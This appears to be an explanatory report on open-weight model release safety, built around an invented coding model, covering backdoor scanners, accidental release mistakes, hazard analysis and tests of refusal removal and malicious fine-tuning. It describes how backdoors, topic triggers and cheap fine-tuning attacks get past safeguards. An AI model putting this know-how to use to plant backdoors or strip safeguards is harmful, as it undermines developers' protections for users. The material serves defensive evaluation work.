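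This would matter for Heron if the maintainers used a modified copy of its own base model to write more repair examples. If someone had given that copy a harmful tendency, Heron might acquire it even though every example was correct. Filtering would not help, because the reviewer would find nothing suspicious to remove.

This laboratory finding concerns simple traits and does not show that a complicated backdoor would pass between models in the same way. A sensible precaution is to record which model generated each part of the data and what that model was made from. The maintainers can then choose a teacher from an unrelated family, or compare Heron's behaviour before and after training on the generated examples, including on subjects unrelated to code.

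### What backdoor detectors can find

Detectors try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Хакер's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026) explains how it works:

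1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text that it has memorised.
2. It picks out suspicious fragments that could be triggers.
3. It gives each fragment to the model and looks for signs of a backdoor. For example, the model may concentrate on the fragment and largely ignore the rest of the input, or its answers may suddenly become much less varied.
4. It ranks the fragments by risk for a person to examine.

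Approximate versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact one. It also works without further training the model. *Sleeper agents*, an attempt to reproduce the method on Mistral-7B, lists the seven models in Microsoft's study. All seven are far smaller than the 176-billion-parameter Qwen model in the BadEngram experiment, so the results may not hold for models of that size.

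Microsoft's researchers say the scanner works best on backdoors with a predictable output, such as a fixed sentence. It may miss a backdoor that puts a different security hole in each program. The trigger can also be hard to find. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor triggered by a subject instead of a particular phrase. AISLE planted it in five models with a small amount of fine-tuning for each. A scanner that searches memorised text for a suspicious phrase might miss this kind of trigger.

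False alarms are a further problem for anyone scanning a whole hub. Suppose 300 of 3 million models have a backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of the clean models. It would correctly flag 270 models and wrongly flag about 30,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The same detector is more useful to a team checking a few models it already has reason to suspect, because a larger share of the flags would be correct.

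Some researchers try to remove backdoors without finding the trigger first. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes work by Huang and colleagues that does this for models that operate tools, and calls the results "encouraging but incomplete". A team that retrains a suspicious model cannot easily tell whether the backdoor is gone, because the model also behaved normally before retraining.

If a backdoor gets past every check, Heron's users can still limit the damage by running the model in an isolated environment with no passwords or internet connection. It can repair Python programs without either. A hidden instruction to steal credentials would then fail, because the model would have no access to them and no way to send them out. Users would still have to review the repaired code, because a backdoor could put a security hole there.

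## Finding mistakes in the release process

People preparing a release can publish private files, untested weights or illegal data by mistake, with no attacker involved. A signature does not prevent this, because a maintainer can sign the wrong file. Gipiškis and colleagues note that formal safety engineering always assumes people can make mistakes. The analyst therefore looks for mistakes the process would not catch, and documented cases are a good place to start.

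### A forgotten test

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and put two of the models on Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft already required its Deployment Safety Board to test whether each model could do harmful things, such as create violent content, and to approve it before publication.

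The researchers deleted the weights a few hours later. The WizardLM team explained on Hugging Face that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new process well and had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test, which checks a model for abusive or otherwise harmful output. The team promised to finish the test and publish the model again.

The deletion came too late because several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One copy was still online more than two years later, in July 2026, when Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in a month. The hosting company OctoAI had also offered the model to its customers as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for "WizardLM" could have missed it. OctoAI ran the missing toxicity test itself within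 days of the release, as described in its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

A missed test means that the developer gave up control of the model before knowing whether it was dangerous. The researchers could release it without the test because they could upload files before the board approved them. A publishing account that accepts only approved files would have stopped them, however little they knew about the process.

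### Private files in public releases

A Microsoft researcher made a different mistake while sharing image-recognition models on GitHub. The download instructions included a link to Microsoft's cloud storage, and the link's permissions gave users access to the whole storage account instead of only the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the security company found backups of two employees' computers there, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

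The link appeared on GitHub in July 2020, and Wiz reported it in June 2023. It was set to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft advises limiting such links to an hour or less.

Microsoft (2023) disabled the link within two days of the report. It found that its own scanner had detected the link but the alert had been dismissed as a false positive, so better detection alone would not have helped. The company concluded that the exposure had put no customers at risk. But disabling the link did not delete any copies that outsiders might have made, and Wiz points out that owners can track the use of these links only if they have turned on logging for the storage account.

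The link also let anyone overwrite the files. Wiz notes that the models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran malicious code on users' computers. An analyst who classified this case only as a privacy mistake would miss the second pathway, in which an honest error lets an attacker target everyone who trusted Microsoft's repository.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, that contained a debugging file meant for internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive with the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it the same day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people copied the code to several GitHub repositories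 within hours, so Anthropic could not undo the leak by correcting the package.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) quotes a security researcher, Roy Paz, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the company is right, the safeguards ran normally and still let the file through, so they had a gap. An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, so any changes Anthropic made after that leak did not prevent this one.

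Open projects build packages in much the same way as Claude Code, so their maintainers can make the same mistake, even though Claude Code is not an open-weight model and the leak did not include any weights. Maintainers can look for this mistake by downloading the finished package on a computer without special access and comparing its contents with a list of the files they intended to publish.

### A reversed sign in training

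Some mistakes happen before anyone prepares a release. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with human judgements. One task was to continue a text in a positive tone. People chose the best of four samples, and the training process used their choices to give the model a reward. It subtracted a penalty, called the KL penalty, when the model's text strayed too far from what the original model would write:

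score = reward − penalty

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers describe how a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. One reading that fits their description is that the code reversed the whole score as well as the penalty inside it:

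−(reward + penalty) = −reward − penalty

The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty that kept the text fluent, so the model still wrote fluently while it learned to produce text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. A check for fluent English would have found no problem.

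The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the error only when it had finished. They could still correct it because this was an experiment and they had not given the model to anyone. Training again was cheap because the tone task needed only about 5,000 human comparisons. Repeating a large model's training run could cost far more money.

### Illegal links in a public dataset

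LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with text. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset contained only links, not images, and that LAION had applied its own filters.

The filters did not remove all the child sexual abuse material from the dataset. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It had computed hashes of the images in March of that year, so the dataset had been public for at least nine months.

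LAION (2024) complained that it learned of the study from journalists only a day before publication. In Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel says the work began in about September. The complaint seems fair because LAION removed the dataset quickly once it knew of the study, so an earlier warning would probably have shortened the exposure.

Cleaning the dataset took until 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations gave LAION hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION could match these against its own records without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. At that rate, someone checking a million random links would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding any.

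LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links no longer work. This bound applies only to images already on the organisations' lists, and an exact hash misses even those if somebody has resized them. The Stanford study also used perceptual hashes, which can match similar images, and analysed the images themselves, which may explain why it counted more suspected cases.

People who still hold the old dataset can compare it with the cleaned version and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison does not reveal which links are illegal. But nobody can make every holder clean their copy. The Stanford researchers, quoted by IT World Canada, said it was difficult to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

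Cleaning the dataset does not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report advised developers to retire such models and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) says the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

### Six mistakes to look for

A team can use these cases to list mistakes to check for before every release. Two of the six types below come from the invented coding model Heron and from a smaller real case.

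- **The wrong file.** A developer of the YuLan language models, IvanHU, in *Note*, admitted to uploading the wrong checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training. It came from phase 27 of training instead of phase 25, almost 20,000 steps later. Both would presumably load and answer questions, so the surest check is to compare the uploaded file's hash with the intended one.
- **A missing test.** The WizardLM-2 researchers forgot a required step. A release system can refuse to publish a model until someone attaches the result.
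- **A test of a different version.** Suppose Heron's maintainers test the model on Monday, fine-tune it again on Tuesday and publish Tuesday's weights with Monday's score. The score is genuine but belongs to another model. If the test report includes the hash of the tested file, a program can compare it with the file in the upload.
- **Exposed secrets or private files.** This includes passwords, internal documents and links that open more than they should. Maintainers should try the published links without logging in, and check whether they can change files as well as read them.
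- **Unlawful data.** LAION's links are the most serious example, but Gipiškis and colleagues also warn that poor quality control during data collection can lead to accidental copyright violations.
- **Documentation that misstates the model.** Benchmark results for YuLan's phase 25 would have been wrong for the phase 27 file. Descriptions of data can also be wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that when organisations share a dataset without proper documentation, the recipients may misunderstand its limits. Someone who did not write the model card can check it by repeating one of its reported results.

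OpenAI's reversed sign does not fit any of these types because it was a training error. It could have harmed users only if another mistake, such as a missing test, had led to the model's release. Listing single mistakes is a poor way to find such combinations, so safety engineers use more structured methods.

### Asking how an approval can go wrong

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in the way people and machines control a process. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces it to an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Leveson and Thomas built the method on that model, and engineers in several safety-critical fields adopted it. An analysis has four steps:

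1. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as the exposure of private data, and which hazards could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information each person or program gets back.
3. It takes each control action, such as "approve the upload", and asks how that action could be unsafe.
4. It works out why someone might take the unsafe action, or fail to take a necessary one.

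In the third step, the team asks the same questions about every action. The table does this for the approval of a Heron release.

| The approval is ... | What could happen | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The only approver is on holiday, so users keep downloading a version with a known flaw | Name a deputy |
| Given wrongly | A maintainer approves weights that nobody has tested | Accept only files whose hashes appear in a test report |
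| Mistimed | A maintainer approves the release before the licence check has finished | Allow approval only after the last check |
| Stopped too soon | The upload ends after the weights, so they run with the old chat template | Publish all the files together or none |
| Continued too long | The approval stays valid after someone changes the files | Tie each approval to one exact set of files |

The first row is easy to overlook because people usually think of release as dangerous and waiting as safe. The last row resembles the Microsoft case, in which someone extended a link that should have expired.

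The fourth step explains a mistake more fully than the label "human error" does. Someone who approved an untested model may have seen a green tick without knowing it was for last week's file. Reminding that person to be careful would do little good, but displaying the file's hash beside the tick might help.

STPA can also find people who have information but no power to act on it. In OpenAI's experiment, the people rating the samples could see the explicit text while the researchers slept, but they could not stop the run. OpenAI suggested a remedy based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt production. In STPA terms, this would add a missing control action, "stop the training", and give it to the people who see the problem first.

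There is some evidence that STPA works for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety scenario and concludes that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends using it alongside model evaluations and emergency procedures, and notes that the leading AI companies do not describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail. This evidence is limited to one analysis of one scenario on paper. To show that STPA prevents mistakes, researchers would need to follow real releases by teams that use it and teams that don't.

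Open models also make the method harder to apply. *From Silos to Systems* points out that an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic and distributed, which makes hazards harder to find. A test result is therefore only a sample of what the model does. The control diagram is also incomplete, because Heron's maintainers may never hear from someone who compresses their model. If the team leaves that person out of the diagram, STPA will not cover the compression.

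STPA does not estimate how likely each unsafe action is, so a thorough team can end up with a list of hundreds and no indication of which to prevent first.

### Combining failures in a fault tree

A fault tree starts with one bad outcome and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Engineers connect the failures with AND gates, which require all the failures below them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one.

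Suppose the outcome is that Heron's release contains a cloud password. This requires three things together (an AND gate):

- A maintainer leaves a password in the files.
- The automatic check fails, because either the scanner misses the password or a maintainer dismisses the alert (an OR gate).
- The other maintainer, who reads through the files, misses it too.

The OR gate records what happened at Microsoft, where the scanner worked and the exposure continued anyway. If the scanner misses 5% of passwords and a maintainer wrongly dismisses 5% of the alerts, the automatic check fails in 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of cases, or about 10%. Suppose that the second maintainer also misses 10%. If the two checks fail independently, the probability that both miss a password is

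0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

But the checks may have a weakness in common. Both might examine the project's folder, while the release program adds another file just before the upload. Suppose that 30% of each check's misses come from such a shared cause. Then in 3% of cases both checks fail together, and the remaining 7% of misses are independent:

0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0349, or about 3.5%

Out of 1,000 releases with a password in the files, about 35 rather than 10 would get past both checks. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, since 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 is still about 3%. Examining the finished package instead of the folder would remove that weakness and bring the share missed by two checks down towards 1% or less. This would help the maintainers more than hiring another reviewer.

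Shared causes of failure are easy to miss when a diagram shows two checks as separate boxes. Two reviewers may rely on the same test report, use the same faulty script, or each assume that the other has read the documentation. For each pair of checks, it is useful to ask which single mistake would make both fail.

Fault trees have other limitations. A team has to think of a bad outcome before it can draw the tree, so a project that never considers illegal images will not draw a tree for them. Fault trees are also of little help in explaining why people act as they do. In the WizardLM-2 case, a tree could include "the team skips the toxicity test" as a failure, but STPA is better at finding causes such as the team's unfamiliarity with a new process.

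The probabilities are uncertain too. Engineers in older industries can often count how many times a valve or a switch has failed. Published accounts of AI release mistakes describe the failures but not how many times the same checks worked in other releases. Mylius's finding concerns STPA, so a team cannot use it to judge whether a fault tree would be accurate for a model release. Until better records exist, the structure of a fault tree is more trustworthy than the overall probability calculated from it.

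Heron's maintainers could collect their own figures by planting harmless fake passwords in 20 trial packages, keeping the packages private and recording which checks find each password. If the automatic check and the second maintainer miss the same two passwords, the maintainers should look for what those two have in common before they trust the 1% figure.

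## Testing what can happen after the release

Once Heron, the invented coding model, is public, anyone can make new versions of it, and its maintainers will never see most of them. They can't test every version in advance, but they can group the likely ones by how someone would make them, produce a few examples of each kind, and measure how these differ from the original.

| Version | Who might make it | What to measure before the release |
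|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights, cleverly worded requests | Anyone | How often the model still refuses |
| Refusals removed on purpose | Someone who can fine-tune a model | What the model can do once it no longer refuses |
| Further training in a harmful skill | A team with money and data | The best score the testers can reach in that skill |
| Fine-tuning for an ordinary job | A business or a hobbyist | Refusals before and after |
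| Compression, or merging with another model | A volunteer | Refusals and ordinary performance |
| Connection to a search engine or other tools | An application developer | What the model does with information it finds |

The first three rows concern deliberate misuse, the next two concern accidents, and the last can be either. A third party may also add a backdoor before republishing a model, which calls for the checks on weights and model files.

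### Describing who might misuse the model

The result of a misuse test depends on the skill and resources the attacker is assumed to have, since a student with a free weekend and a state laboratory would get very different results from the same weights. Developers often leave that assumption vague. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found phrases such as "well-resourced" and "low-skilled" with no explanation of what they meant. The company Magic was more precise, describing in one case an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Most of the twelve companies mainly build closed models. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

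Zhang's taxonomy replaces these labels with six attributes. The table gives the two ends of each scale.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into an existing interface | Develops methods that nobody has used before |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant to the harm | Has an expert's intuition and can innovate |
| Organizational capacity | One person, or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more people |
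| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang based the financial levels on what real attacks cost, and the time levels partly on records of terrorist planning, though only 272 of the 1,360 cases in those records had usable dates. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the time intruders spent inside a network before detection, which leaves out their preparation. The boundaries between the levels are therefore rough.

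Two profiles that would both fit the label "moderately capable actors" can call for different tests. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with little money and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using participants with real expertise. The second is a group of five criminals who have more money and technical skill but know little about their targets and want a quick profit. Here the test should measure whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge, over several sessions in a short period.

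The scales can still be misapplied. Zhang puts the researcher at the second level of technical sophistication (running a model on one's own equipment) but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the first level. The criminals' profile places them at the level for people who own and control their infrastructure, although they rent it. Users of the scheme should write down the reason for each level so a colleague can check it.

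The criminal group is the more relevant profile for Heron because a model that finds errors in programs could also help someone find weaknesses to attack. The profile describes what such a group could do, but not how many such groups exist or how likely they are to choose Heron.

### One skilled team and many users

Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale with four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools.
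- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build complex systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

A professional team can remove a safeguard once and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download even if they lack the skill to remove the safeguard themselves. Analysing each group separately would miss this and make ordinary users seem harmless. If a specialist takes 40 hours to remove Heron's refusals and 10,000 people download the altered copy, the effort comes to about 14 seconds per user.

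The analyst therefore needs one profile for whoever makes the derivative and another for whoever uses it. The maker's profile determines which modifications to test, and the user's determines who should use the modified model during the test and with what equipment. Ordinary users may still lack the hardware to run the largest models, but they can use a derivative that somebody offers as an online service.

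### What refusals hide

The simplest test of deliberate tampering removes a model's refusals and repeats the safety tests. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between the two results the safety gap. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

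Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered models with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. If we apply the 5% and 95% figures to both ends of the family, the calculation looks like this:

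| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Largest | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap between what a model will do with its safeguards on and with them removed grows with the model's size, because larger models know more and refusals only hide that knowledge. A developer who tested the models with safeguards on would see almost no difference between the smallest and the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues found roughly this pattern, except that one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied unusually often even before anyone altered it.

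Tampering sometimes damages a model. Models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though larger models lost less. A second method, which edits the weights without further training, caused almost no loss. A developer who tried only the first method might wrongly conclude that attackers have to accept a worse model.

The measure multiplies a model's knowledge on harmless questions by its willingness to answer dangerous ones, so it overstates the danger if the model is worse at answering the dangerous questions. Two families are also too few to show that the gap widens in every family. Even so, a low score on a test of harmful answers means little to Heron's maintainers until they have repeated the test without the refusals.

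### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Removing refusals exposes the knowledge already in a model, but a determined attacker could also add more through further training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

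They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They made three kinds of change:

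1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they added specialist data and trained the model to search the web while it worked.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden text.

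They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The change was most visible in a set of long-form biology questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts. But it was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, although some differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological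 risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In larger practice networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

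Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone inside a live network would probably attract attention long before finishing.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. This result contributed to the decision to release the original model.

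### How much a worst-case test can establish

A successful tampering test shows that an attacker could get at least as much out of a model as the testers did. It cannot rule out that someone with better data or a different method would get more, so Tse and colleagues go too far in saying that these tests give a tighter upper bound on what someone could get out of a model.

Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their tests. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Each of these could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. They also did not tamper with the three rival open models, which could have the opposite effect. Those models may be more capable than their scores suggest, so gpt-oss may have added less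 to what was already available.

OpenAI also tested its own product. Nobody had a better training system for the job, but an outside team would have had less reason to stop early. The work with SecureBio only partly addresses this concern, because OpenAI helped run those tests too.

The result also becomes less reliable over time, because the software around the weights that people downloaded in 2025 improves even though the weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a system that tracks progress and divides work among several agents performed better than a simple one. The same weights could therefore become more dangerous without retraining. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. For an open model, the developer should also watch for changes in tools that other people build.

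A worst-case test can sometimes be run for less than a million dollars. The criminal group in Zhang's second example has between $50,000 and $1 million and at most a week. If Heron's maintainers chose that profile, they could limit their attempt to a week and report the limit with the result, so that readers know the test excludes a better-funded attacker.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

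A model's refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning that knowledge at all. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed texts related to biological threats from the training data for some models but not others.

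A program searched every document for terms on a list. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, including many harmless ones. A less strict version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged safe. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

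The filtered models knew much less about the chosen subjects, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. (Each step processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.) The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning over ten times better than models given safeguards after training.

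That is the best published result for this kind of protection, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour, this comes to:

17 × 2 × $4 = $136

The attacker that OpenAI imagined had a budget thousands of times larger. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can withstand a cheap attack that defeats other safeguards, but it doesn't show what a well-funded team could do, particularly with better data.

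The filtered models also had a weakness even without fine-tuning. They could use a passage containing the answer if it came with the question. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because experts search better than novices and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

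A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, stopped the models from using the supplied passages. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar results in biology to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had this reduction in biology data, possibly because half of a large biology collection is still enough to learn from. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to settle the question, and the two teams also used models of very different sizes. A developer cannot assume that a filter worked because it removed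 a lot of text, so the finished model still needs to be tested.

### Why safeguards fail sooner than expected

The developers of a new safeguard are usually the first to test it, and their results tend to look better than later ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method as the first to withstand the demanding attacks its developers tried. Dombrowski and colleagues report that other researchers then removed the safeguard by making small changes to the attack's settings. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because in earlier tests it had also made models less fluent and less capable in other subjects.

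Casper and colleagues see this as a general pattern. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when a different team attacks, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. With 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples are 625 steps. Anyone comparing two claims of durability should first convert them to the same unit, preferably the cost of the attack. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

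An attacker can also try again. Suppose that any one choice of settings has only a 5% chance of defeating a safeguard, and that the attempts are independent. Over 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An attacker needs only the best of the 50 attempts, so a test report should give the most successful attempt and the total number of attempts. The average result would make the safeguard look misleadingly strong.

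Some tests overlook easier attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested whether attackers could get around safeguards against harmful fine-tuning by using well-known, simpler methods to get harmful answers without fine-tuning. Without these attacks, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time against the protected models. The attacks raised the figure to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

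This finding matters when a team chooses which threat actors to test against, because a defence that stops a professional attacker may not stop an amateur. In these cases the defences were designed for the harder attack, and a less skilled person might have got through. Casper and colleagues also found that researchers have rarely tested tamper-resistant models against deliberate use of compression, merging and other common modifications. A sensible test starts with the attack that takes the least effort and moves on to more demanding ones.

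### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Someone can weaken a safeguard without trying to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. When O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data showed no more knowledge of the dangerous subjects than before. Tse and colleagues describe research in which as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

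One explanation, from work by Jain and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin layer of behaviour on top. Refusal may be part of that layer. A business that trains the model to answer customers' questions adjusts the same weights, and nothing in its data trains it to keep refusing. Filtering does better here because it leaves no hidden ability for the new training to uncover.

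Heron itself may have this problem. Its maintainers fine-tuned a company's base model on repaired programs and then tested only how well the new model repaired code. If the fine-tuning weakened the company's built-in refusals, the coding test would not have shown it. The maintainers are both downstream users of the base model and developers of a new one.

They could give both models the same harmful requests, but a short test might miss a change. Suppose that the base model refuses 98% of the requests and Heron only 90%. With 20 requests, there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that Heron would refuse every one and the test would miss the change. With 100 requests, Heron would almost never refuse them all.

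Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how easily fine-tuning weakens its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit includes two sets of harmless training examples, one with 50 and one with 1,000. Heron's maintainers could fine-tune trial copies on both, and on a third set that resembles the data their users are likely to train on, such as a company's own code. If refusals fall sharply after 50 examples, the documentation should warn users to repeat the safety test after any fine-tuning. Only people who read the documentation will see the warning, but they are mostly the honest users whose mistakes it is meant to prevent.

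### A flaw that spreads and a fix that doesn't

Suppose the company behind Heron's base model discovers that the model often recommends an outdated, insecure way to store passwords. Heron probably does the same, and the volunteer's compressed copy may too. Tse and colleagues count this spread of flaws among the accident risks. A business that uses two different products to guard against errors may find that both derive from the same model.

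The company can only offer a corrected version. Heron's maintainers would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new base model, because they could not just copy the corrected weights into their own. They would then have to rerun their tests and publish the result, and the volunteer would have to compress it again. Each person in the chain has to hear about the flaw, care about it and have the time to act.

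If 60% of publishers at each stage adopt a fix, and a model can receive it only through its parent, the share of models that have it shrinks with each round of modification:

| Rounds from the base model | Share with the fix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% |
| 5 | 0.6^5 = 8% |

The real figures would depend on who the publishers are, since a few popular derivatives may account for most of the use. If so, persuading their publishers to update would help far more people than the table suggests. The company could therefore begin with the most downloaded derivatives. It could also compare weights to find derivatives whose publishers don't name the parent model.

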